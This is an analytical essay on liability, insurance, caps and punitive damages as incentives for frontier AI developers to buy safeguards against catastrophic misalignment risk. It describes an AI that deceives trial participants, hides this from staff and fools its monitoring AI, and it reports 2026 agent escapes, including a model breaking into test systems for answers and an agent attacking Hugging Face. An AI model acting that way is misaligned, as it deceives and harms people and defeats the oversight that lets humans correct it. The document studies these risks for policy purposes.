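Liability can give a company perverse incentives when the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a $1 billion developer could make a design change that removes a 10% chance of a $500 million harm but adds a 1% chance of a $100 billion harm. Even if it estimates both risks correctly, its own expected liability falls by $40 million, because it could pay only $1 billion of the larger harm. The public's expected loss rises by $950 million.

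Trout was surprised to conclude that insolvency is not the main thing distorting safety decisions at the leading companies. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times. This is only an intuition, but it matches the table's result for any well-funded developer with a low q.

### Subsidiaries, foreign companies and open models

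Only assets that a court can reach count. A parent company worth $500 billion could release its riskiest system through a subsidiary that holds $1 billion. Shareholders, including a parent that owns all the shares, generally aren't liable for a company's debts. If that protection held, the safeguard would be worth $15 million to the group instead of $150 million. Studies of other hazardous industries suggest that some firms respond to this incentive.

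Courts can sometimes hold the parent company responsible, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell thinks that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent that approves each release fits that description well, but a passive investor doesn't.

Trout considered xAI less judgment-proof than other startups, partly because Musk, the world's richest man, was backing it. But Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company or a court made him pay. SpaceX now owns xAI, which raises the same question of whether SpaceX's assets would be available to victims.

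Weil warns that victims may also struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in their country, as already happens with many cyberattacks. If a developer has $50 billion at home but only $100 million within reach of American courts, the safeguard saves it $1.5 million under strict liability. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Governments that build their own systems are even harder to hold liable, because sovereign immunity generally protects them from suits.

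Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder to collect damages. Meta has published such models and could pay a large judgment, but a small laboratory can publish one too, even if it has no office or paying customers in the countries where people use the model. The person who modifies and deploys the model may have almost no assets. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable even for a somewhat modified version, but by the time the court rules, the developer may have gone out of business while copies of its model are still running.

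### Existing insurance, and Anthropic's warning

AI companies already carry some liability insurance, which Trout divides into three main kinds. Technology errors and omissions policies may pay if a developer's negligence leads an agent to give false information or introduce a bug. General liability policies may pay for injuries and property damage when the AI is part of a physical product. A few cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security hole. Few of these policies mention AI, but insurance brokers expected them to cover most of the AI losses seen by 2025.

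These insurance policies would help much less in a catastrophe. They exclude some kinds of disaster and limit what the insurer pays for each underlying mistake. Under a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million for a data breach, even if it leads to 50 lawsuits. A fault in one widely used model could injure millions of people and count as a single claim.

When Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, it warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that insurers might lack the expertise, and that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

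The warning may be partly legal caution, and it doesn't estimate the probability or size of the loss. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has made indemnity promises with no upper limit. The harm in the running example is more than six times that settlement. If insurance ran out, Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss until their shares were worthless, and the victims would bear the rest.

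### Harms that leave no one to sue

If AI caused human extinction, its developer would pay nothing, however large its assets, because nobody would be left to bring a claim. Weil points out that the same is true of a disaster that leaves survivors but no working courts.

The formula for expected payments therefore needs another factor, the chance that someone can still sue and collect. For extinction, this factor is zero. Suppose the safeguard also removed a 0.1% chance of extinction. A developer that fully believed this figure would still value the safeguard at $150 million under strict liability, because preventing extinction would not reduce the damages the developer expects to pay.

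A developer that believed misaligned AI could kill everyone would have a much stronger motive to prevent it than the threat of damages, since its founders and their families would die too. Neither motivates a developer that dismisses the risk, because it doesn't expect the catastrophe to happen.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and notes that governments are judgment-proof against existential harm too. A state can back an insurer after a $100 billion disaster, but it can't compensate anyone for human extinction. In his later article, he says that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction if the two risks are correlated. Better ways of detecting deception in a model might well reduce both risks, but a sandbox strong enough to stop today's agents might not contain a far more capable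 one.

### Expecting the government to step in

A company that could pay may still expect that it won't have to. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting public help "charity hazard", and he thinks governments can't credibly promise to withhold that help after a major disaster. Bessent's refusal of a liability shield doesn't bind a later government facing millions of victims and a collapsing industry.

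A rescue is likely when the disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the industry seems too important to lose. Trout thought in 2025 that politicians of both American parties increasingly saw AI as vital to the economy and national security.

Suppose a developer with ample assets and accurate beliefs expects a 70% chance that the government would pay for all the damage. Under strict liability, the safeguard is then worth 30% of $150 million, or $45 million, to the developer, who skips it. Under negligence, it is worth $60 million, so the developer still buys it. This discount multiplies with the others, so several mild discounts together can be enough to make a developer skip the safeguard. A developer with a belief factor of 0.8, $8 billion in assets and a 50% chance of a government bailout counts only 32% of the true saving, or $48 million under strict liability.

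The government can also help a company in less obvious ways than a bailout. It might contain the damage at its own expense, pay relief to victims who would otherwise have sued, or give the company cheap loans and new contracts. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that this kind of help was quite limited, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services. He also points out that a disaster might provoke harsh regulation instead. A developer that expects a backlash has less reason to count on a rescue.

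How much a government rescue weakens the incentive depends on who loses money. If the government takes over the company and leaves the shareholders with nothing, they have as much reason to fear a catastrophe as in an ordinary bankruptcy. But if it also repays the lenders in full, they no longer need to worry about the developer's safety. Lenders are among the few outsiders who might have insisted on the safeguard when the founder saw no need for it.

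## Setting or removing a cap on liability

A liability cap limits what a company must pay for one incident, so it weakens the incentive to take care in the same way as a shortage of assets. The formula for expected payments now takes the smallest of the company's assets A, the harm D and the cap C:

p × min(A, D, C).

A $5 billion cap makes no difference to a developer with only $1 billion, because it couldn't pay more than $1 billion even without the cap. But in the running example of a $10 billion harm, the cap halves the exposure of a developer that could pay the full amount.

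### What lifting a cap changes

Suppose a legislature caps liability at $2 billion and the developer has ample assets. Under strict liability, the $50 million safeguard now reduces the developer's expected liability by 1.5% of $2 billion, or $30 million, so even a developer with accurate beliefs skips the safeguard. Under negligence, the reduction is $40 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

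| | Safeguard saves, with a $2 billion cap | Safeguard saves, with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured developer, q = 1 | $30 million | $150 million |
| Uninsured developer, q = 0.1 | $3 million | $15 million |
| Uninsured developer, q = 0.001 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Any developer fully insured at a fair premium | $30 million | $150 million |

Removing the cap leads the developer who estimates the risk accurately to buy the safeguard, which costs $50 million. For the developer with q = 0.001, removing the cap raises the safeguard's perceived value by only $120,000.

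The last row is different because the insurer sets the premium using the outside estimate. The safeguard cuts the premium from $40 million to $10 million if liability is capped, and from $200 million to $50 million if it is not. A fully insured developer therefore buys the safeguard when there is no cap, even if its founder dismisses misalignment risk. But such a founder would never pay those premiums voluntarily, so removing a cap affects a dismissive developer mainly when the law also requires it to buy insurance.

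### Nuclear power, oil and space launch

Congress has capped liability for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor owners bear all the liability for damage to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defenses. The money comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out:

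- Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most the market offers.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds $15 billion.
- A 5% surcharge on those payments can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to pay victims more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

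The private layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has exhausted that layer, and the costliest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments. But the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

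Under the shared layer, a company with one reactor would contribute at most about $166 million after its own accident, roughly 1% of the total, and every other owner would contribute the same for each of its reactors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which every frontier developer would owe a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. If five developers split the $10 billion harm equally, the one that releases the system faces only $2 billion, so the safeguard is worth at most $30 million to it. But the safeguard would reduce the other four's expected payments by $120 million in total. If they take the risk seriously and the fifth does not, they have good reason to press it to install the safeguard, or even to pay for it themselves. However, a developer that estimates the risk accurately would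 buy the safeguard if it faced the full $10 billion, but under this arrangement it has too little reason to buy it on its own.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 holds companies strictly liable for oil spills but caps the damages they owe. For offshore oil and gas facilities, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* raised the cap to $167,806,900 in 2023. The company must also pay the full cost of removing the oil. A company loses the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence or willful misconduct, or by violating a federal safety regulation.

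The exception to the cap for breaking a regulation would work best on developers who dismiss the risk, because a court can apply it without asking how likely anyone thought an accident was. But it depends on detailed safety rules, and few exist for frontier AI. Gross negligence would be harder to prove, since the developer could again call experts to testify that the danger was remote.

Under a scheme that Congress created in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration calculates the "maximum probable loss" from each commercial space launch, and the launch company must show that it can pay that amount, usually by buying insurance. For injuries and damage to the public, the calculation includes any loss with at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The required amount cannot exceed $500 million. Above the insured amount, the government may pay claims up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars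 (about $4 billion today) if Congress provides the money. Beyond that, the company is liable again, so the scheme isn't strictly a cap on liability.

The company's own optimism doesn't directly affect the amount. A 2% risk is 200,000 times the one in ten million threshold, so a regulator using this method for AI would have to count the $10 billion harm. With a $500 million ceiling, though, the safeguard would reduce a fair premium by only $7.5 million. An AI version would need a much higher ceiling. It would also need a way to calculate losses from misalignment, and methods for that are far less settled than those for falling rockets.

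### The trade that defenders of a cap propose

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the liability rules for nuclear power to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. They would give up most defenses based on their own care or the victim's conduct, and in return the law would cap their liability. Only the developer would be liable, so victims could not sue the businesses that used its model.

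Trout argues that a cap gives up less than it seems to, because a company's assets already limit what victims can collect. If the cap is well above what developers could pay, and they must insure up to it, more money is available to compensate victims than before. A known maximum also lets insurers work out how much capital they need. Without one, Trout thinks, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive and would discourage useful innovation. Having a single defendant reduces litigation and keeps one disaster from producing claims on many different policies.

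However, neither the developer nor its insurer pays for harm above the cap. Suppose a second hazard has a 0.2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $200 million, the same as the first. With a $20 billion cap, the developer or its insurer expects to pay only 0.2% of $20 billion, or $40 million. A $50 million precaution that halved this risk would prevent $100 million of expected harm but save them only $20 million. The cap therefore directs safety spending away from the worst disasters.

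Trout thinks companies can probably do only so much about extreme risks. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make them any more careful, and thinks it would just reduce AI development. But less development may be the right result if the remaining risk is that large. Weil similarly argues that the system is working if a company has to slow down because it can't afford its premiums.

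A $200 billion cap is also far above what Trout thought commercial insurers would cover for one company, which was at most $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $200 billion loss would consume almost a fifth of it. Private insurers could plausibly handle a cap near $20 billion, but that would leave most of a $200 billion disaster unpriced. Trout proposes that the government insure risks too large for private insurers.

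Insurers may not need a cap on liability, since every policy already limits what the insurer pays. Weil's version relies on this limit by requiring developers to carry a minimum amount of cover and leaving them liable for everything above it. A cap is necessary for insurability only if the law makes developers insure their entire liability. Otherwise, it mainly protects the assets of companies like Alphabet, which could pay far more than $20 billion.

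Making the developer the only defendant is a particular problem when its founder dismisses the risk. Business customers who fear being sued might insist on better safeguards, and exclusive liability would remove that fear. All the legal pressure would then fall on the one party that doesn't believe in the danger, so the scheme would depend heavily on the insurer.

The parties would probably also disagree about what counts as a critical occurrence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which AI incidents should qualify for insurance, and over how much liability and coverage each level of severity should carry. If a loss exceeded the cap, the developer would want the accident to count as a critical occurrence, while victims who could prove negligence might prefer ordinary law, which has no cap.

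### Limits on fines

California's SB 53 caps the fines the state can collect from AI developers, but not the damages victims can recover. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The fines are for breaking the act's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, following it and reporting serious incidents. Victims of a $10 billion harm could still sue for the full amount under ordinary tort law.

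A fine can influence a developer that the threat of damages can't, because the state can impose it without waiting for a catastrophe. A developer with q = 0 still expects a fine if it doesn't publish a framework, since anyone can see that the document is missing. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to buy the $50 million safeguard. If the developer had promised the safeguard in its framework, it could be fined $1 million for breaking that promise, but it would still save money by doing so, and it could avoid the fine as well by never making the promise.

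Fines can do more when detailed safety rules stand behind them. The federal government pays the damages for nuclear accidents at Department of Energy sites, so the contractors who run them owe victims nothing in the end. But the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and willful ones. (For nonprofit contractors, the fines can't exceed their management fees.)

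Illinois went further than California with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. Starting in 2028, it requires large frontier developers to have an annual third-party audit. A developer that dismisses misalignment risk might well not pay for one voluntarily. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law gives victims no right to sue for violations, so only state officials can enforce it. Victims can still bring ordinary tort claims, and the law doesn't cap damages.

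### Shields for developers who meet conditions

A liability shield, or safe harbor, is in effect a cap of zero for companies that qualify. Its value depends on what a company must do to qualify. Suppose a developer qualifies by installing the $50 million safeguard. It expects the shield to save it q × $200 million, so it accepts only if q is above one quarter, the same threshold as under negligence. A developer with q = 0.001 thinks the shield is worth $200,000 and turns it down.

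If the condition is instead a report that costs $100,000, even the dismissive developer accepts it. But a developer with accurate beliefs accepts it too, and then has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, which it would have bought under ordinary strict liability. A shield with a cheap condition therefore requires almost nothing of the dismissive developer and weakens everyone else's incentive to take precautions.

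Under a February 2026 Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol. Critical harms include at least $1 billion of property damage, or death or serious injury to 100 people, caused by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. This would include $10 billion of damage caused by a misaligned agent's hacking.

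The protocol had to summarize the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. A developer that expected no trouble could comply by describing the light testing it already did. The exception for recklessness would rarely apply to a developer that sincerely disbelieved in the risk. The bill also waived both documents if the developer didn't "reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer that considered all its models harmless could easily say so, though a court could find that belief unreasonable.

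The threshold would also have created a strange incentive, because a developer could owe $900 million for an accident that cost $900 million but nothing for one that cost $2 billion.

OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. It missed its committee deadlines, and the state senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Lobbying for a liability shield may be evidence that a company takes the risk seriously. A company that really put q at 0.001 would have little reason to spend much on lobbying for one, unless its lawyers or investors were more worried than its founder.

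California's SB 813 set a more demanding condition, offering protection from tort suits to developers that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Those standards could have included the $50 million safeguard, but then developers with q below one quarter would have had no reason to take part. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, who would compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

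Connecticut enacted a milder version in the spring. Its pilot program allows the state to approve up to five certifiers, and their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Because the protection is partial, a careful developer keeps more of the incentive that liability provides, but a developer that dismisses misalignment risk has even less reason to apply.

| Measure | What it limits | Would a dismissive developer have to do anything costly? | Status |
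|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Fines, to $1 million | It must publish and report, but can choose its own safeguards | In force |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Damages for the largest harms, to zero | No | Stalled in May 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Damages, for certified developers | Perhaps, but it could decline to join | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Nothing directly, though certification helps in court | Perhaps, but it could decline to join | Enacted in 2026 |

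By December, proposals in Congress had moved away from protecting developers. A September draft from Senate negotiators would have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override could have shielded developers from liability if courts had read "AI laws" to include ordinary tort claims. None of the three main frontier AI bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared on December 4 would override stronger state laws. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government block a dangerous release, even if the developer thought the danger unlikely.

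## Using punitive damages for harms no one could pay for

Even without a cap on liability, a company can't pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe could leave no courts to make it pay. The law therefore has to charge developers for risks that large before the catastrophe happens. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed doing this through punitive damages. If an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, and the way it happened suggests the outcome could easily have been catastrophic, the court would also charge the developer for having risked that catastrophe.

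*Insuring emerging risks* (2024) also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable risks. Weil presented the idea again at Harvard in February 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

### From a small harm to a large award

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, hides this from the staff, and fools a weaker AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The participants fall ill and sue. This is a warning incident, meaning a harm that is small enough to compensate but reveals the risk of a far larger one. The court would then take four steps.

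1. It compensates the victims. If 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, they receive $10 million.
2. It asks what risk of an uninsurable catastrophe a reasonable person would have seen when the developer trained or released the system. Weil supposes a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion harm, which is $2 billion in expectation.
3. It asks whether precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Here they probably would, since a developer that stopped its system from deceiving people would make other kinds of deception less likely too.
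4. It adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

Each participant would receive about 200 times their loss. Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund instead.

A developer can't lower the award by sincerely disbelieving in the risk, because the second step uses a reasonable person's estimate. Weil also wants experts to leave the incident out of that estimate, since nobody knew about it at release. The incident would be ambiguous evidence anyway, because it suggests that the system was badly misaligned but also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, as the developer will probably withdraw it. He did say in the AXRP interview that the way a system failed can reveal what its makers knew or should have known.

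### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, which is its probability multiplied by its size.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to expect from the developer's conduct.
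- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose N is $1 billion and a system is certain to cause two injuries of $50 million each. In the first, it deceives people, and the elasticity is 1. In the second, a simple bug crashes a company's servers, and the elasticity is 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so the deceived people receive $833 million and the owner of the servers receives $167 million. The developer pays $1 billion in total, mostly for the deception, which is more closely connected to the catastrophic risk.

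The formula can't by itself exclude injuries that are weakly connected to the catastrophic risk, because it only compares each elasticity with the average. If the server crash were the only injury, EP ÷ EA would be 1 and the owner would collect the whole $1 billion, although preventing crashes would hardly reduce the catastrophic risk. So a court would first have to apply Weil's broader condition that the steps a company would take to avoid the small harm must also tend to reduce the large one.

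CT is also ambiguous, in a way that can change the award enormously. Weil defines it as expected harm, but later says a court would mainly have to estimate the harm the system actually did. Suppose the drug-trial incident had only a 10% chance of happening. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, and the formula gives punitive damages of $20 billion. If CT is instead the $10 million of actual harm, the award is $2 billion, as in Weil's example. But the developer then expects to pay only 10% of that, or $200 million, for a risk valued at $2 billion.

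Only the larger award makes the developer pay for the whole risk in expectation. It also fits an older argument for punitive damages by the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whom Weil cites. If a company has to pay for only one in four of the harms it causes, it should pay four times the loss each time it does. The calculations below therefore use expected harm for CT.

N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil would have experts examine one route to catastrophe at a time, testing whether the system is capable of it and then how likely the system would be to do it. If there were a 10% chance that a system could take over critical infrastructure, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would if it could, the risk from that route would be 1 in 100,000. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum, since the experts won't think of every route.

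### Awards that are themselves too large

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a loss valued at $100 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If a warning incident has a 1% chance of happening, punitive damages of $1 billion for that incident would cost the developer only $10 million on average. The award would have to be $100 billion for the developer's expected payment to reach $1 billion.

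Very few companies could pay a $100 billion award. If the warning incident had a 1% chance of happening, a developer with $20 billion in assets would expect to pay at most $200 million, a fifth of the $1 billion expected harm. If the incident had a 10% chance, the award would be only $10 billion, and the same developer could pay in full. The proposal therefore works best when warning incidents are likely and the developer is rich. Weil recognizes that if a system had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, no company could pay an award that reflected that risk.

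$100 trillion is a low figure for human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, even before the court adjusts for the chance of a warning incident.

Wrongful-death law could produce the opposite result. In almost every American state, it gives no compensation for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil points out that damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero if courts applied this rule literally. He doubts they would, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

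Courts would also need to decide which harms are uninsurable. Weil said in 2024 that insurance policies usually covered at most around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could buy more coverage. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe ordinary damages for harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would count toward N.

### What a dismissive developer expects to pay

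Under Weil's proposal, the court sets the award, but the developer estimates its own chance of facing one. If a developer puts the chance of the warning incident at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%, its expected cost from the $100 billion award is $1 million instead of $1 billion, and if it puts the chance at zero, it expects to pay nothing.

By contrast, a developer that expects small incidents but no catastrophe agrees that the warning incident has a 1% chance. Its expected liability is therefore $1 billion, the same as for a developer that fully accepts the risk, provided it believes a jury would award punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

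In the running example, suppose the developer has $1 billion in assets, so it could pay only a tenth of the $10 billion harm. Its system has a 50% chance of a $20 million incident, which the $50 million safeguard would cut to 25%. The safeguard would also reduce the expected harm beyond the developer's assets from $180 million (2% of $9 billion) to $45 million (0.5% of $9 billion). The punitive award after a small incident would therefore be $360 million without the safeguard and $180 million with it, and the developer could pay either amount.

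| What the developer believes | Value of the safeguard, compensation only | Value of the safeguard, with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| The outside estimates are right | $20 million | $155 million |
| There will be small incidents but no catastrophe | $5 million | $140 million |
| Every harm is a tenth as likely as outsiders think | $2 million | $15.5 million |
| There will be no harm | $0 | $0 |

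The table assumes strict liability. Punitive damages restore the full incentive for a developer that believes the outside estimates but has too few assets. They also lead the developer that expects only small incidents to buy the safeguard, which ordinary compensation could not do even if that developer had unlimited assets. The developers in the last two rows still don't buy the safeguard.

The second row assumes that the developer expects the jury to adopt the outside estimate. A developer that considers a catastrophe absurd may expect the jury to agree and award no punitive damages. The safeguard is worth $50 million to the developer only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the jury will adopt the outside estimate.

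When the AXRP host raised disagreement about AI risk, Weil accepted that Meta might not worry much about liability, because Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, didn't really believe in existential risk. Weil proposed compulsory insurance to address this. But LeCun's more recent comments about leaking sandboxes suggest that he does expect incidents, so he may be closer to the second row than the last.

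Weil says that companies might never have to pay punitive damages, because ideally the expectation of paying would make them careful enough to avoid the incidents. But a developer that expects no harm would change its behavior only after it was ordered to pay. In the running example, the small incident is 25 times as likely as the catastrophe, so the order would probably come before a catastrophe, and other developers would see it too.

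### The 2026 escapes as warning incidents

Warning incidents are now happening, which was uncertain two years ago. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other (LawAI 2026). Porcaro describes the British case, in which a model tried to break into the institute's testing systems to find the answers to an impossible test.

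The attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate for Weil's proposal, because it had an outside victim and modest reported damage. Suppose Hugging Face lost $2 million, a jury put N at $1 billion, and an incident like this had a 50% chance of happening. The punitive damages would be $2 billion.

The two sides would probably disagree most about which precaution was missing. OpenAI could blame a weak sandbox and argue that a stronger one would have prevented this attack but would not make a far more capable system safer. Hugging Face could argue that the real failure was training agents willing to attack strangers, a failure much more closely connected to a catastrophe. If the jury accepted OpenAI's explanation, Weil's condition about overlapping precautions would not be met, and Hugging Face would receive only its $2 million.

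### The malice requirement

Weil considers the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages a much bigger obstacle than getting courts to adopt strict liability. State courts could drop the requirement, but Polinsky and Shavell made a strong economic case for a different approach decades ago and courts didn't follow it. One reason may be that many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way to condemn bad conduct, and it seems wrong to condemn a company that was merely careless, or not even careless.

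Ramakrishnan thinks some AI developers may already meet the requirement. He argues that a company that admitted it couldn't reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behavior and released its model anyway "would invite a punitive damages award". That may be true of a company that understood the danger, but probably not of one that dismissed it.

A state legislature can remove the requirement, either for AI or for all torts, and Congress could do so nationally. Weil expects legislation to be necessary, although he notes that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always limit liability. Many of the state legislators he had spoken to by 2024 were afraid of offending the technology lobby. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he later worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make developers strictly liable when an AI does something that would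 be a tort if a person did it, and no user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated it. These bills would make a much smaller change than charging developers for catastrophes that didn't happen.

### The constitutional limit on ratios

The Supreme Court reads the Constitution's guarantee of due process as a limit on punitive damages, and a statute can't override that limit. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected a $2 million punitive award to a car buyer whose loss was $4,000. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, though it left room for higher ratios when very bad conduct causes a small financial loss.

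Weil's drug-trial award has a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 200 to 1. A $100 billion punitive award for a $10 million injury would have a ratio of 10,000 to 1. If courts capped the ratio at 9 to 1, the victims would receive $90 million in punitive damages. A developer that put the chance of the incident at 1% would then expect to pay $900,000 in punitive damages for a risk with an expected harm of $1 billion.

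The limit weakens the incentive less when the small incident is more costly or more likely. In the running example, 9 times $20 million is $180 million, half of the award without the safeguard. A developer that expects only small incidents would value the safeguard at exactly its $50 million price, so it would have no financial reason to buy it.

*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) supports Weil's argument. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Someone injured in the drug trial might also have died in a catastrophe, but the potential harm to them is a tiny fraction of the potential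 harm to billions of people.

Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court's concern that defendants should have fair notice of how severely the law could punish them. That seems right about notice, but it doesn't answer the objection in *Philip Morris*, because juries would still be charging the defendant for potential harm to people other than the plaintiff. A legislature could try to avoid the problem by making the extra payment a civil penalty owed to the state, but the Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines. Sending part of an ordinary punitive award to a public safety fund could raise the same Eighth Amendment question.

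Some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, on the grounds that a wrongdoer shouldn't be able to pass its punishment to someone else. This is a problem for Weil's proposal, which relies on insurers to deal with developers who dismiss the risk. A statute that adopted his punitive damages would also need to make them insurable.

### Trout's objections

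Trout objects that Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate due process, and would require a change that affects all of tort law. Weil agrees that changing punitive damages only for AI would be odd. But he expects the effects elsewhere to be minor, because federal rules already displace much of tort law in many other fields with a risk of catastrophe, such as nuclear power.

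Trout also objects that small harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Weil answers that the proposal needs only a high probability of at least one warning incident before a catastrophe. The escapes of 2026 support Weil on the number of incidents, but they are weaker evidence of a correlation, because experts still disagree about whether better sandboxes would help against a much more capable system.

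Trout also expects courts to estimate the correlation ad hoc, ignoring much of the available information and reaching results that vary widely from case to case. Weil replies that regulators would need similar estimates to know how strict their rules should be, and would have to make them before a system had failed. He also thinks errors don't matter much as long as juries are right on average.

Unpredictable jury awards that are right on average give a developer the right incentive only if it can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, but juries are equally likely to choose $50 million or $1.95 billion. A developer with $1 billion in assets would pay only $525 million on average, because it couldn't pay the larger award in full. Juries also may not be right on average. Viscusi's experiments suggest that juries can award more against a company because it did a careful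 risk analysis.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a more mechanical rule, which he called "foom liability". A court would count how many warning signs from a list were present, such as the AI improving itself, and the damages would grow exponentially with that number. If each sign doubled the damages, four signs would multiply them by 16. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and many of the signs are matters of degree. But it has an advantage against a dismissive developer, since the jury wouldn't have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Weil accepts that a legislature could require juries to use a fixed formula if someone designed a good enough one.

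Finally, Trout thinks punitive damages would send developers a noisy signal about what to fix, and that hiring good lawyers might look like a surer investment than improving safety. If a company faces a $2 billion claim, lawyers who raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points are worth $200 million to it. The tests Weil wants for estimating N could make the signal clearer, because a developer could run them before release and see which results would increase the damages it might owe.

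But the developer would have to be willing to run those tests, and Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of punitive damages discourages testing even under strict liability. Weil's proposal would reduce the problem, since the developer would owe punitive damages whether or not it knew about the danger. The court would also count what the developer should have known. Even so, a test that reveals a dangerous capability could raise N, and often only the developer can run it.

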